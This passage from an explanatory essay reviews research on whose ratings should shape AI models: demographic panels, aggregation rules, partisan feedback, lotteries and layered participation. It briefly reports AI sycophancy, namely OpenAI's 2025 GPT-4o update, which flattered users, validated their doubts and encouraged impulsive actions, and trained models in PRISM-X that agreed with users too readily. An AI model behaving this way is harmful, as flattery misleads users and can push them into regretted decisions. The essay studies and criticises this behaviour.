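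This is good evidence that one mixed international crowd can stand in for another. It is much weaker evidence that different kinds of people agree, because Hitzig and colleagues didn't compare groups such as women and men, or Kenyans and Japanese. Sixty per cent is also only ten points above chance, perhaps partly because the replies were quite similar. Each set consisted of an earlier favourite and two rewrites of it.

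The full rubrics contain many conflicting criteria. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for the advantages alone, without moral or religious commentary, while another called for the reply to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. A shorter version of the rubrics keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

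*HumT DumT* (2025) used PRISM to study how human-like people want a chatbot to sound. Participants tended to prefer less human-like answers, and their race, gender, age and familiarity with the technology made no significant difference. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people preferred answers edited to reduce risk 66.8 per cent of the time. Location, language and experience had no significant overall effect, but native speakers of South Asian languages were about 50 per cent less likely than native English speakers to prefer the edited answers. Because that difference is large even though the overall effect of language was not significant, the study may have been too small to show whether language matters.

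### When everyone rates the same conversations

Researchers can avoid differences in topic by giving everyone the same material. For *DICES*, a dataset from Google, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. After they removed 19 careless raters, 104 remained, nearly half of them from the youngest age group.

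Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. About 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". Raters within every ethnic group often disagreed, but Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on one measure, and white raters did on two others.

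*Labels have Human Values* (2026) examined how much of the disagreement in DICES disappears when researchers sort the raters into groups. Sorting by gender alone removed very little, but combining gender with ethnicity, age, locality and education removed substantially more. Part of that reduction is probably automatic, because smaller groups contain fewer people who can disagree.

Studies of other material also attribute most of the variation to things other than demographics. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined whether people called tweets sexist. The tweet itself accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8 per cent. Yet the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times as high for annotators from Africa as for the comparison group. If half of the comparison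 group would call a tweet sexist, about 6 per cent of the African annotators would. A gap that wide adds little to the total variation if few of the annotators are African.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. Their statistical model treats each rating as the sum of a baseline, the rater's general strictness, the item's general severity and an error:

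rating = baseline + rater + item + error

They then measured how much of the difference in strictness between raters disappears when the model also includes demographics (age, gender and usually ethnicity) or the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values. An asterisk marks cases where the addition significantly improved the model.

| What people judged | Demographics | Cultural zone |
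|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI-generated images | 8.9%* | 2.6%* |
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% | 18.4%* |
| Chatbot replies (PRISM) | 2.7%* | 1.4%* |
| Chatbot safety (DICES, American and Indian raters) | 7.4%* | 7.6%* |
| Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Offensive comments | 0.8%* | 5.2%* |
| Toxic posts | 5.6%* | 0.4% |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1.6%* | 3.3%* |

The average for each is about 5 per cent. These figures measure only whether one group is stricter than another overall. Two equally strict groups can still object to different things, for example if one is offended by attacks on religion and the other by attacks on gay people.

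To look for such cases, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether their people's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they put more weight on security or on self-expression. For each item they estimated *H*, the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. The score for one quadrant, *q*, is the probability that it alone would object:

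S = H_q × (1 − H_a) × (1 − H_b) × …

Here a, b and so on are the other quadrants with enough raters. An item counts as culturally sensitive if one quadrant's score is above 0.5. For example, a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church scored about 0.98 because all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant called it harmful and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

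Roughly 10 per cent of items were culturally sensitive in most of the datasets, so a panel without the right quadrant would have labelled them safe. But the method requires only three raters per quadrant, and with so few, chance can produce what looks like a cultural difference. If two quadrants had three raters each and every rater had a one-in-three chance of objecting, the method would flag about 19 per cent of items even with no cultural difference. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 13 per cent rate in DICES, which had about 52 ratings per conversation. However, the overall share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3 per cent when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

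So the choice of raters would hardly have changed the label for most items, but it would have decided the label for a small share. Simulating raters to save money is a poor way to find those items. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably predict the judgements of each quadrant. Yao and colleagues found that simulated members of the four Asian cultures varied less than real people and tended to resemble adults under 45 more closely than older ones.

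### What ratings leave out

Small differences between groups' ratings may also mean that ratings are a poor record of values. Two groups that disagree about religion can easily agree about which answer is clearer. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their preferences in the PRISM conversations about values and controversies. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy. Even when the two answers expressed very different values, people rarely gave that as their reason.

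Asking people directly about their values also has problems. In the same project, participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants also answered twice, once with their own view and once with what they believed their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. A developer that asked people in Japan how a model should behave there might therefore record different values depending on whether they gave their own views or what they believed Japanese society expected.

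Participants' ratings also depend on which answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests in a local language, each with four replies. One was a language model's ordinary reply. The researchers had prepared the other three, two of which leaned towards opposite values while the third was balanced. For someone struggling with a loss, one reply might offer the comfort of faith and another a secular thought about healing.

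Zhang and colleagues gave each choice a score of 0 for the traditional reply, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular one. They scored choices between security and self-expression the same way. People's average scores varied widely within every country. They then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. The models' scores covered only 41 per cent of the range of people's scores.

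This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Each person saw only about seven requests on each scale. If everyone chose at random among the three prepared replies, about a quarter would still score below 0.3 or above 0.7. The researchers scored the models on three times as many requests, so luck affected the models' averages less.

Raters usually compare answers from separate runs of a model. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional answer, and only 30 per cent contained one that stressed security. A panel could include people with a full range of religious views and still record no disagreement about faith if all four answers were secular.

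The answers in PRISM also varied little, even though they came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge go through those answers and always pick the one that leaned further towards a chosen value, such as tradition. Models trained on these choices barely moved towards that value, because the answers had differed so little. PRISM might therefore have recorded larger differences between groups if people had seen a wider range of answers.

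As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-focused answer rose to 53 per cent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can compare people's choices on the same material. The prompt doesn't specify which values count as diverse, so the range of values still depends on the model.

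## How the choice of people changes model behaviour

Two groups can rate replies differently and still produce the same model, because preference training uses comparisons between replies, and these are not affected by how generously a group scores overall. Suppose younger raters give two replies 80 and 70 out of 100, while older raters give them 60 and 50. The older raters are 20 points stricter, but both groups prefer the first reply, so training on either group's ratings would push the model towards it. A third group that gave the replies 69 and 71 would have an average score much closer to the younger raters' than the older raters' is, but training on its ratings would push the model towards the second reply.

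Real differences in preference can also fade if training is light. Researchers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on people's comparisons without building a separate preference model. A reply's score, *s*, depends on how much likelier the model has become to give it:

s = β × log(probability now / probability before training)

DPO puts these scores into the usual preference formula, so if 70 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the gap should again be about 0.85. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the model's odds of giving A rather than B would have to rise nearly 5,000-fold to produce that gap. Light training may stop long before then, so the number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment partly determine how much of the raters' preference the model picks up.

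Training a model for a particular group can make it less like that group. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measures how closely models matched survey respondents before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture. The German fine-tuning improved the match with respondents in Germany in only 18 of 48 comparisons. The Mexican fine-tuning did no better with respondents in Mexico, and the average match got slightly worse in both countries.

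### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Anthropic tested the effect of changing who writes a model's principles by training a model on rules written by the public. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of changing who rates a model's replies. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge replies to requests about gender. Many of the requests were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The model had no safety training, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

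Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups, such as women and men, and used DPO to train a separate copy of the same model on each set. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies. A "point" in the table is a hundredth of the scoring scale.

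| Groups compared | Quality rated | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | Women's model was 3.4 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 27% higher | Liberals' model was 5.0 points more aware |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' odds were 44% higher | White participants' model was 4.7 points more aware |

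The differences in ratings are differences in odds, which makes them look larger than they are. If half of the women gave a reply a high toxicity rating, about 45 per cent of the men would. If half of the white participants considered a reply emotionally aware, about 59 per cent of the Black participants would.

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies than liberal and white participants did, but GPT-4o-mini gave the models trained on their ratings lower scores for it. These more generous raters may have given high marks to replies that GPT-4o-mini would have marked down, so training may have discouraged such replies less. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to how liberal and white participants rate emotional awareness. The researchers did not ask Black participants to judge the finished models, so the lower score doesn't show that the model trained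 on their ratings would serve them worse.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for white participants, 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black participants. An alpha of 0.33 means that conservatives disagreed with one another about two-thirds as much as chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

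With so much disagreement, two samples of women might also produce noticeably different models. The experiment didn't compare two such samples, so it is hard to tell how much of the 3.4-point gap comes from gender and how much from the particular women and men who took part. The gaps were fairly consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people, so either explanation could account for that consistency.

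### How developers combine the ratings

About three people rated each reply, and they gave different ratings 85 per cent of the time. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling these differences and compared each trained model with the original.

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 points |
| Take the majority's rating | 15.8 points |
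| Use one person's rating | 14.6 points |
| Keep only replies that everyone rated the same | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. The difference of 8.4 points is more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, 22 per cent more than the 19.8 points achieved with yes-or-no ratings. The choice of training method had a still larger effect. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points, compared with 2.0 for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards the best of several replies that the model generates.

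Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Keeping every rating may have worked better than majority voting partly because it leaves about three times as many ratings. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per reply, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Averaging also hides disagreement, although it lets every rating affect the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for preserving disagreement. The result for yes-or-no ratings is less certain, because the researchers converted them from participants' answers on a five-point scale.

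Majority voting can override the preferences of a minority that a developer worked to recruit. Suppose ten people, three of them blind, rate two replies explaining how to cancel a subscription on a website. The first describes the button to click as the green one on the right, and the second gives the button's name. The seven sighted raters slightly prefer the first, giving it 5 and the second 4. The three blind raters give the first 1 and the second 4, but a majority vote still picks the first.

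| Rule | First reply | Second reply | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's rating | 5 | 4 | Prefer the first |
| Average rating | 3.8 | 4.0 | Prefer the second |
| Every comparison kept | 7 people prefer it | 3 people prefer it | Prefer the first, less strongly |

With majority voting, the developer would get the same result from the seven sighted raters alone. Keeping every comparison records the blind raters' view, but the first reply still wins because a comparison doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Averaging scores takes strength into account, but it also gives more influence to people who tend to use the ends of the scale, whether or not they care more.

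Majority voting suits some tasks. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right rule for combining annotators' answers depends on why the developer wants them. If five doctors each have a 70 per cent chance of diagnosing a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, it needs the proportion of people on each side, because disagreement is part of what it is trying to measure.

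Raters may instead have authority because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win others. But the blind raters would lose whenever sighted people preferred directions based on colour, even slightly. Coyne accepts that a developer may need to give some groups extra weight when their preferences differ sharply from the majority's.

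A developer could also train a system to predict each rater's opinions separately and decide later how to combine them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that such systems are more accurate for people who agree with others, and that having more ratings from a person makes no significant difference. The systems would therefore tend to be least accurate for people with unpopular opinions, who have the most to gain from having their opinions predicted separately.

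### Feedback from partisan audiences

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested a much sharper contrast by training two copies of the same model on feedback from different audiences. One audience was 90 per cent Democratic and 10 per cent Republican, and the other was the reverse. They simulated both audiences using the answers of real Democrats and Republicans in Pew surveys.

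For each of 500 survey questions, the model generated eight answers. Fifty simulated raters each preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular. After training two copies of the model, the researchers gave both 160 new questions on which the parties differed widely. They ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models. On average, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy trained with mostly Democratic raters leaned further towards answers that Democrats favoured.

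Lighter training almost removed the effect. After one pass through the data instead of two, with adjustments a third as large, the Qwen copies differed on 3.1 per cent of the new questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 per cent. With lighter training, a developer could therefore collect very different feedback from two audiences and see little difference between the resulting models.

The simulated audiences were also more divided than real ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 70 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans choose the first. A real audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans would favour that answer by 66 to 34. In the experiment, every simulated person would take their party's majority view, so the split would be 90 to 10 and people who disagree with their own party would not be represented. Törnberg and colleagues describe the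 experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in commercial products.

The effect could spread to subjects that the feedback did not cover. The researchers removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from training and then tested the models only on that subject. The Qwen copies still chose different answers 39.8 per cent of the time, about as often as before. Mistral showed a consistent partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied by subject. For some models, a developer that collects feedback only on immigration may also change what the model writes about taxes.

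### When users select themselves

When a developer trains on feedback from its own users, the raters select themselves by choosing the product and then clicking its feedback buttons. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to pick Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. Seventy-one per cent went back to a model they had preferred earlier.

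These choices could push models apart. A model with slightly more conservative users would learn from their feedback, become more attractive to other conservatives and then learn from them too. Törnberg and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 users and four models. Each model has a political position, *z*, between −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and after every round it moves:

new z = z + η × (average feedback − z) − λ × z

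η is how strongly the model responds to its users, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back towards the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. If a model's feedback stayed at an average of 0.32, about what a 90 per cent conservative audience would give, the model would settle at roughly 0.27. If λ were 0.05 instead, it would settle at 0.16.

Small initial differences between the models grew in the main simulation, but only because users cared enough about politics when choosing between them. The researchers set the strength of that concern near the upper end of the range the experiment with real people supports. They don't predict that AI products will divide along party lines, and they haven't tested whether users would notice the differences their training produced.

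A developer can weaken the process by pooling feedback from different audiences. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gradually replaced the partisan feedback given to each copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B with feedback from the general population.

| Share of feedback from the general population | New questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
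| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could easily change if they repeated the experiment. In the last row, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8 per cent is probably random variation. The similar figures for Qwen and Mistral under lighter training may also be mostly random.

A company that pools feedback from all its users still gets none from people who chose a competitor, or from people who are affected by the model but don't use it. If one group makes up most of the users, it will also dominate the pooled feedback. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could share reference data or common standards, but they expect companies to resist because each has its own customers to please.

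Individual users may lose little when a model is trained on everyone's pooled ratings rather than adapted to each person. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. They had trained one version of a Llama model on everyone's earlier ratings, and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants talked to both versions and the original without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Most of the improvement therefore came from what participants' preferences had in common.

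One preference they shared was a liking for flattery. An AI judge found that both trained versions agreed with users too readily and tried harder to befriend them than the versions without this training. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the replies. Selecting a more diverse group wouldn't solve this if people of every background reward flattery in a short test.

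OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Training for the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

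OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction more weight. The people who click feedback buttons are a self-selected group, but a representative sample might well have clicked the same way. A click records only whether a user liked a reply at the time, and a user can enjoy a flattering reply but later regret having acted on it.

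### Comparing the selection criteria

Nobody appears to have trained the same model separately on feedback from affected people, experts, a representative sample and a panel drawn by lot, and compared the results. PRISM's earlier simulation compared groups, but it let them choose between finished models. The closest training experiment, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), compared a panel drawn by lot with a representative sample and with everyone available.

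Researchers used PRISM's ratings to train four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For the first, they used LEXIMIN, a lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 raters who matched American adults on seven characteristics. They trained the second on ratings from PRISM's representative American sample and the third on ratings from all 1,394 raters. For the fourth, they also used everyone's ratings, but weighted each rater by their chance of being selected in the lottery.

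The researchers then had an AI model, GPT-5.2, write 3,000 questions based on the rules that Anthropic's American participants had supplied. GPT-5.2 also ranked the models' answers to each question. A model earned 4 points for first place and 0 for last. All the trained copies received the same number of updates, so those with less data went through their data more often.

| Source of feedback | Raters | Times through the data | Average score |
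|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| Representative sample | 230 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness brings a model closer to the public's values, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. They prove that weighting everyone by their chance of selection is equivalent, on average, to training on panels drawn by the lottery. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the copy of the model trained with these weights should have done about as well as the copy trained on the panel. Against the unweighted copy, the panel's copy won 62 per cent of direct comparisons and the weighted copy only 52 per cent.

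The panel may have come out ahead by chance, since the researchers drew only one. Repeated training on the same comparisons may also explain the result. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training of the panel's copy of the model, but that copy still went through the data more than 12 times. They also did not train a copy on comparisons from 145 people chosen without quotas. The panel was less American than its demographics suggest, since only 56 of its members took part from the United States.

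The test also favours feedback from people who resemble the American public, because the researchers scored the models against rules written by a representative sample of Americans. A model trained by psychiatrists might break some of those rules because the psychiatrists knew of a danger that the public had overlooked, and the test would count that as a failure.

An AI judge can't easily stand in for the different groups either. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants and rank the same conversations. Overall, it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the participants did, but it picked an individual's favourite only 40 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69 per cent of the time.

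Researchers trained only open models with at most 20 billion parameters in these experiments, most of which compared people by demographics or party. The results show that changing the raters can change a model, but not how large the effect would be in a much larger commercial model that also learns from a written specification and many other sources.

A fair comparison of the four criteria would need groups of equal size, the same requests and the same amount of training. It would also need several draws of each group to measure how much the results vary by chance. For requests like the tobacco plan, the groups could be smokers, doctors, a cross-section of adults and a panel chosen by lot. Each group would then judge all four models without knowing which one it had helped to train.

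## Combining the criteria and deciding who selects

A trial like that might well find no overall winner, because each of the four criteria suits a different sort of question.

| Criterion | Question it suits | Whom it leaves out | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Narrow decisions that put a known group at risk, such as whether to imitate living artists | People harmed in ways nobody predicted, and people not yet born | Finding people and comparing their stakes | The people later harmed belong to groups that nobody invited |
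| Having relevant knowledge | What will happen if a model replies in a certain way | People without credentials or a recognised kind of experience | Experts' time, and outside checks on who picks them | Equally qualified experts give opposite advice |
| Mirroring a population | What most people want from a broad default, such as the one for the tobacco plan | People outside the sampling frame, and in effect small minorities | Small payments to a thousand or more people | A sample from a different panel gives a different answer |
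| Being drawn by lot | Trade-offs that take days to understand | Most people, including nearly everyone who ignores the invitation | Thousands of invitations and several days of each member's time | A second panel reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence |

A developer would see most of these signs only if it paid for a second group or tracked harm after release. But it can use different criteria for different decisions.

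Jauhar and colleagues suggest changing who participates as a project goes on. They borrow an "hourglass" pattern from Jon Elster's work on how countries write constitutions. In that pattern, the public has most influence at the beginning and the end, and a small closed assembly bargains in between. For AI, a wide range of people would help decide what problem to solve, specialists would build the system, and the wider group would return near the end. Training non-specialists to join the technical work could take more resources than their advice justifies.

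A participant in a consultation on the draft paper objected that nobody knows in advance when someone will have something useful to say. Jauhar and colleagues answer that the pattern is only guidance, and that an urgent warning, for example about bias in how developers prepare the data, should override it. This seems sensible for court software or a cancer test. A general-purpose model has no particular problem for the public to discuss at the beginning, so only the later parts of the pattern apply to it.

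### Different people at different layers

Suresh and colleagues respond to the participatory ceiling by dividing the work into three layers, named after parts of a building. The base model is the "foundation". Above it, a "subfloor" serves one domain, such as clinical care or journalism, with its own adapted models, data, audits and rules. Nonprofits, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would own most of this layer. The "surface" is a single application, such as a tool in one clinic.

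One example is software that transcribes a medical appointment and drafts a note for the patient's record. It might mistranscribe an unfamiliar accent, repeat a stereotype or record something the patient wanted to keep private. If each clinic checked the software separately, each would have too few recordings of less common dialects, and hundreds of clinics would repeat the same work.

In the proposal, patient organisations share that work in the domain layer. An organisation in a mostly Black community collects recordings of African American Language and names maternal health as a risk to check, and Black midwives describe the mistakes to look for. Another organisation collects the accents and idioms of an Asian American immigrant community and names mental health as a risk to check. Together they adapt one transcription model and keep auditing it for both risks. Each clinic then decides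 with its patients and staff whether to use the tool. Patients can opt out, and can check a summary before it enters their record.

Different criteria could then apply at different layers. A clinic can reach the patients its software affects. The domain groups can look for people with relevant knowledge, including the midwives. A cross-section of the public or a panel drawn by lot could focus on the few defaults that belong to no domain.

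The clinical example is hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed it with a specialist. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes the closest thing to a test, a two-year project in Montréal in which 30 community organisations helped adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a general image model, for designing public spaces. The organisations supplied 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria, and participants compared pairs of images on those criteria. When residents later judged the results, 700 judgements favoured the adapted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The adapted model won 70 per cent of the judgements that expressed a preference, but only a third of the total. Mushkani reads the neutral judgements as a sign that residents need to discuss their values further, though some may mean only that both images were equally good.

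A serious objection to the layered design is that everything in the upper layers inherits the base model's faults. A model trained to write confident summaries may leave out a patient's doubts about when a pain began, in every clinic that uses it. An audit could reveal the problem, but the clinics might need the developer to fix it. Product builders also cannot override the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec.

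Suresh and colleagues reply that people organised by domain can put pressure on the developer. Few journalists could afford a lawsuit, for example, but they could negotiate payment for their articles through a union such as the NewsGuild. Hospitals that buy a lot of software might also bargain collectively. This is a good answer for domains that have money or something else the developer needs, but it offers less to tenants whose landlords use a model to compare applications.

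The proposal also leaves responsibility unclear. Apple can remove an app that breaks its store's rules, but nobody has settled who should be responsible for harm that starts in a base model and reaches an application through a domain layer. Someone also has to set the boundaries between domains. Suresh and colleagues warn that a very broad domain, such as the whole English language, could concentrate power again. The tobacco request could belong to business or to health, and the two might want different replies. If the founder types it straight into ChatGPT, OpenAI controls both the application and the base model, with no outside group in between.

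### The public sets the aims and experts write the rules

A developer could also divide the work by asking the public what a model should achieve and experts how to achieve it. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried this with requests about mental health. They give the example of Alice, who rates replies to someone in a medical crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she isn't a doctor and may rate the more dangerous reply higher. Her rating would then reflect both a value that most people share and a mistaken prediction.

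The researchers recruited about 600 people to represent the American public, along with seven mental-health experts. They divided requests into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations, and followed the same steps for each:

1. About 300 members of the public discussed their hopes and fears on Remesh, an online platform that Konya's company runs. GPT-4 turned the most widely supported statements into draft aims.
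2. The experts spent two hours improving the aims.
3. About 300 members of the public voted on the improved versions. An aim needed more than 75 per cent support overall, and more than 66 per cent in the group that liked it least.
4. The experts, with help from GPT-4, wrote between 9 and 27 rules for meeting the aims.

The experts then judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each aim. A rule's score for one aim is

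φ = share of experts who expect it to help − share who expect it to hurt

Averaging these scores over all the aims gives the rule its weight, *w*. To grade a reply, GPT-4o gives it a mark, *m*, from −1 for breaking a rule to 1 for following it. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A reply that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

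Public support for the final sets of aims was between 96 and 98 per cent, and at least 92 per cent in every group the researchers examined, including supporters of each political party. An earlier process that asked the public to approve a whole policy on mental health had reached 76 per cent support. The scores also correlated well with experts' opinions of 65 replies, at 0.84. When the experts thought one reply served the aims and another didn't, the first scored higher about 96 per cent of the time.

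Broad aims are easy to agree on, so the near-unanimous support is less impressive than it looks. Almost everyone could accept that a model should respect people's lawful choices and protect public health. The tobacco request is difficult because these aims conflict, and an expert can't tell from people's approval of both which should take priority. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for shared aims and that future work should deal with conflicting ones.

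The experts also had more influence than the division of labour suggests. They rewrote the public's aims before the vote and judged whether the replies met those aims. The rules' average weight was only 0.35, the score a rule would get if half the experts expected it to help and 15 per cent expected it to hurt. A rule that serves one aim well and has no effect on the others also gets a low weight. Psychiatrists can disagree about what good care is, so another seven experts might have written noticeably different rules. The researchers did not train a model on the rules or measure whether any user fared better.

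Even so, the method improves on asking people like Alice to rate replies, at least where most of the disagreement is about what will work.

### Letting different people have different models

People who disagree about a default can sometimes each have the one they prefer. A model could learn each user's preferences, or a developer could offer several defaults, as OpenAI has said it might one day do. The founder would get a plain business plan, and a user who wanted the ethical questions would get a plan that included them. The benefit may be small for ordinary conversations, since participants in PRISM-X rated a personalised model only slightly above one trained on everyone's feedback.

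A more ambitious idea is to build a system from models contributed by many people. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, asked 236 researchers for language models from their own work and received 61. They kept the 32 that did best on trial questions and tested 14 existing methods for making models work together. Some methods send each request to one suitable model, some have several models criticise one another's answers, and others blend the models' parameters.

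The best combinations beat Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, by about 17 per cent on average, although the Llama model has 2.4 times as many parameters as all 32 contributions together. Most methods worked better with more models, but those that picked one model for each request sometimes got worse, because picking well became harder. The comparison used mainly models from 2024, so it doesn't show that such a system could match today's best models.

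Feng and colleagues want contributors to be able to join or withdraw their own models. That could be difficult because the three best methods all changed the contributed models' parameters, which may make it hard to separate one contributor's influence from another's. The contributors were academic laboratories, whereas a patients' group would need money and technical help to take part. The rule used here would also have removed the group if its model did badly on general tests. Whoever builds the combined system still chooses the participants, here largely by competence.

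Personal models serve the people who use them. A landlord could choose one that compares tenants the way the landlord wants, and the tenants would have no model of their own in the decision. Someone who wants to impersonate a stranger would choose the most permissive model available. A combined system might include a model from a tenants' association, but the landlord's request might never reach it.

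Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) agree in *Democratic AI is Possible* that individuals should ideally make most choices about how they use AI. They see a stronger case for a collective decision when it affects outsiders, when those people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of deciding together. A paragraph of ethics in a business plan mainly affects the person who asked for the plan, so a developer could reasonably let users decide whether to include it. The decision about whether a model will write in a real person's name meets all three conditions.

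### Who chooses the criterion

Under all these designs, someone still has to decide which criterion applies to which question, and that decision can sometimes settle the outcome. Suppose a developer knows that founders prefer the plain tobacco plan and doctors prefer the reply that discusses ethics. If the developer then decides to consult people with medical knowledge, it has nearly chosen the reply as well.

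The developer could let other people choose the criterion, but it would first have to choose those people. Doctors might say that knowledge matters most, while founders might point out that their businesses are at stake. Asking a cross-section of adults assumes that they are the right group to ask. Every choice of people seems to require an earlier choice about who makes it, which is the boundary problem again.

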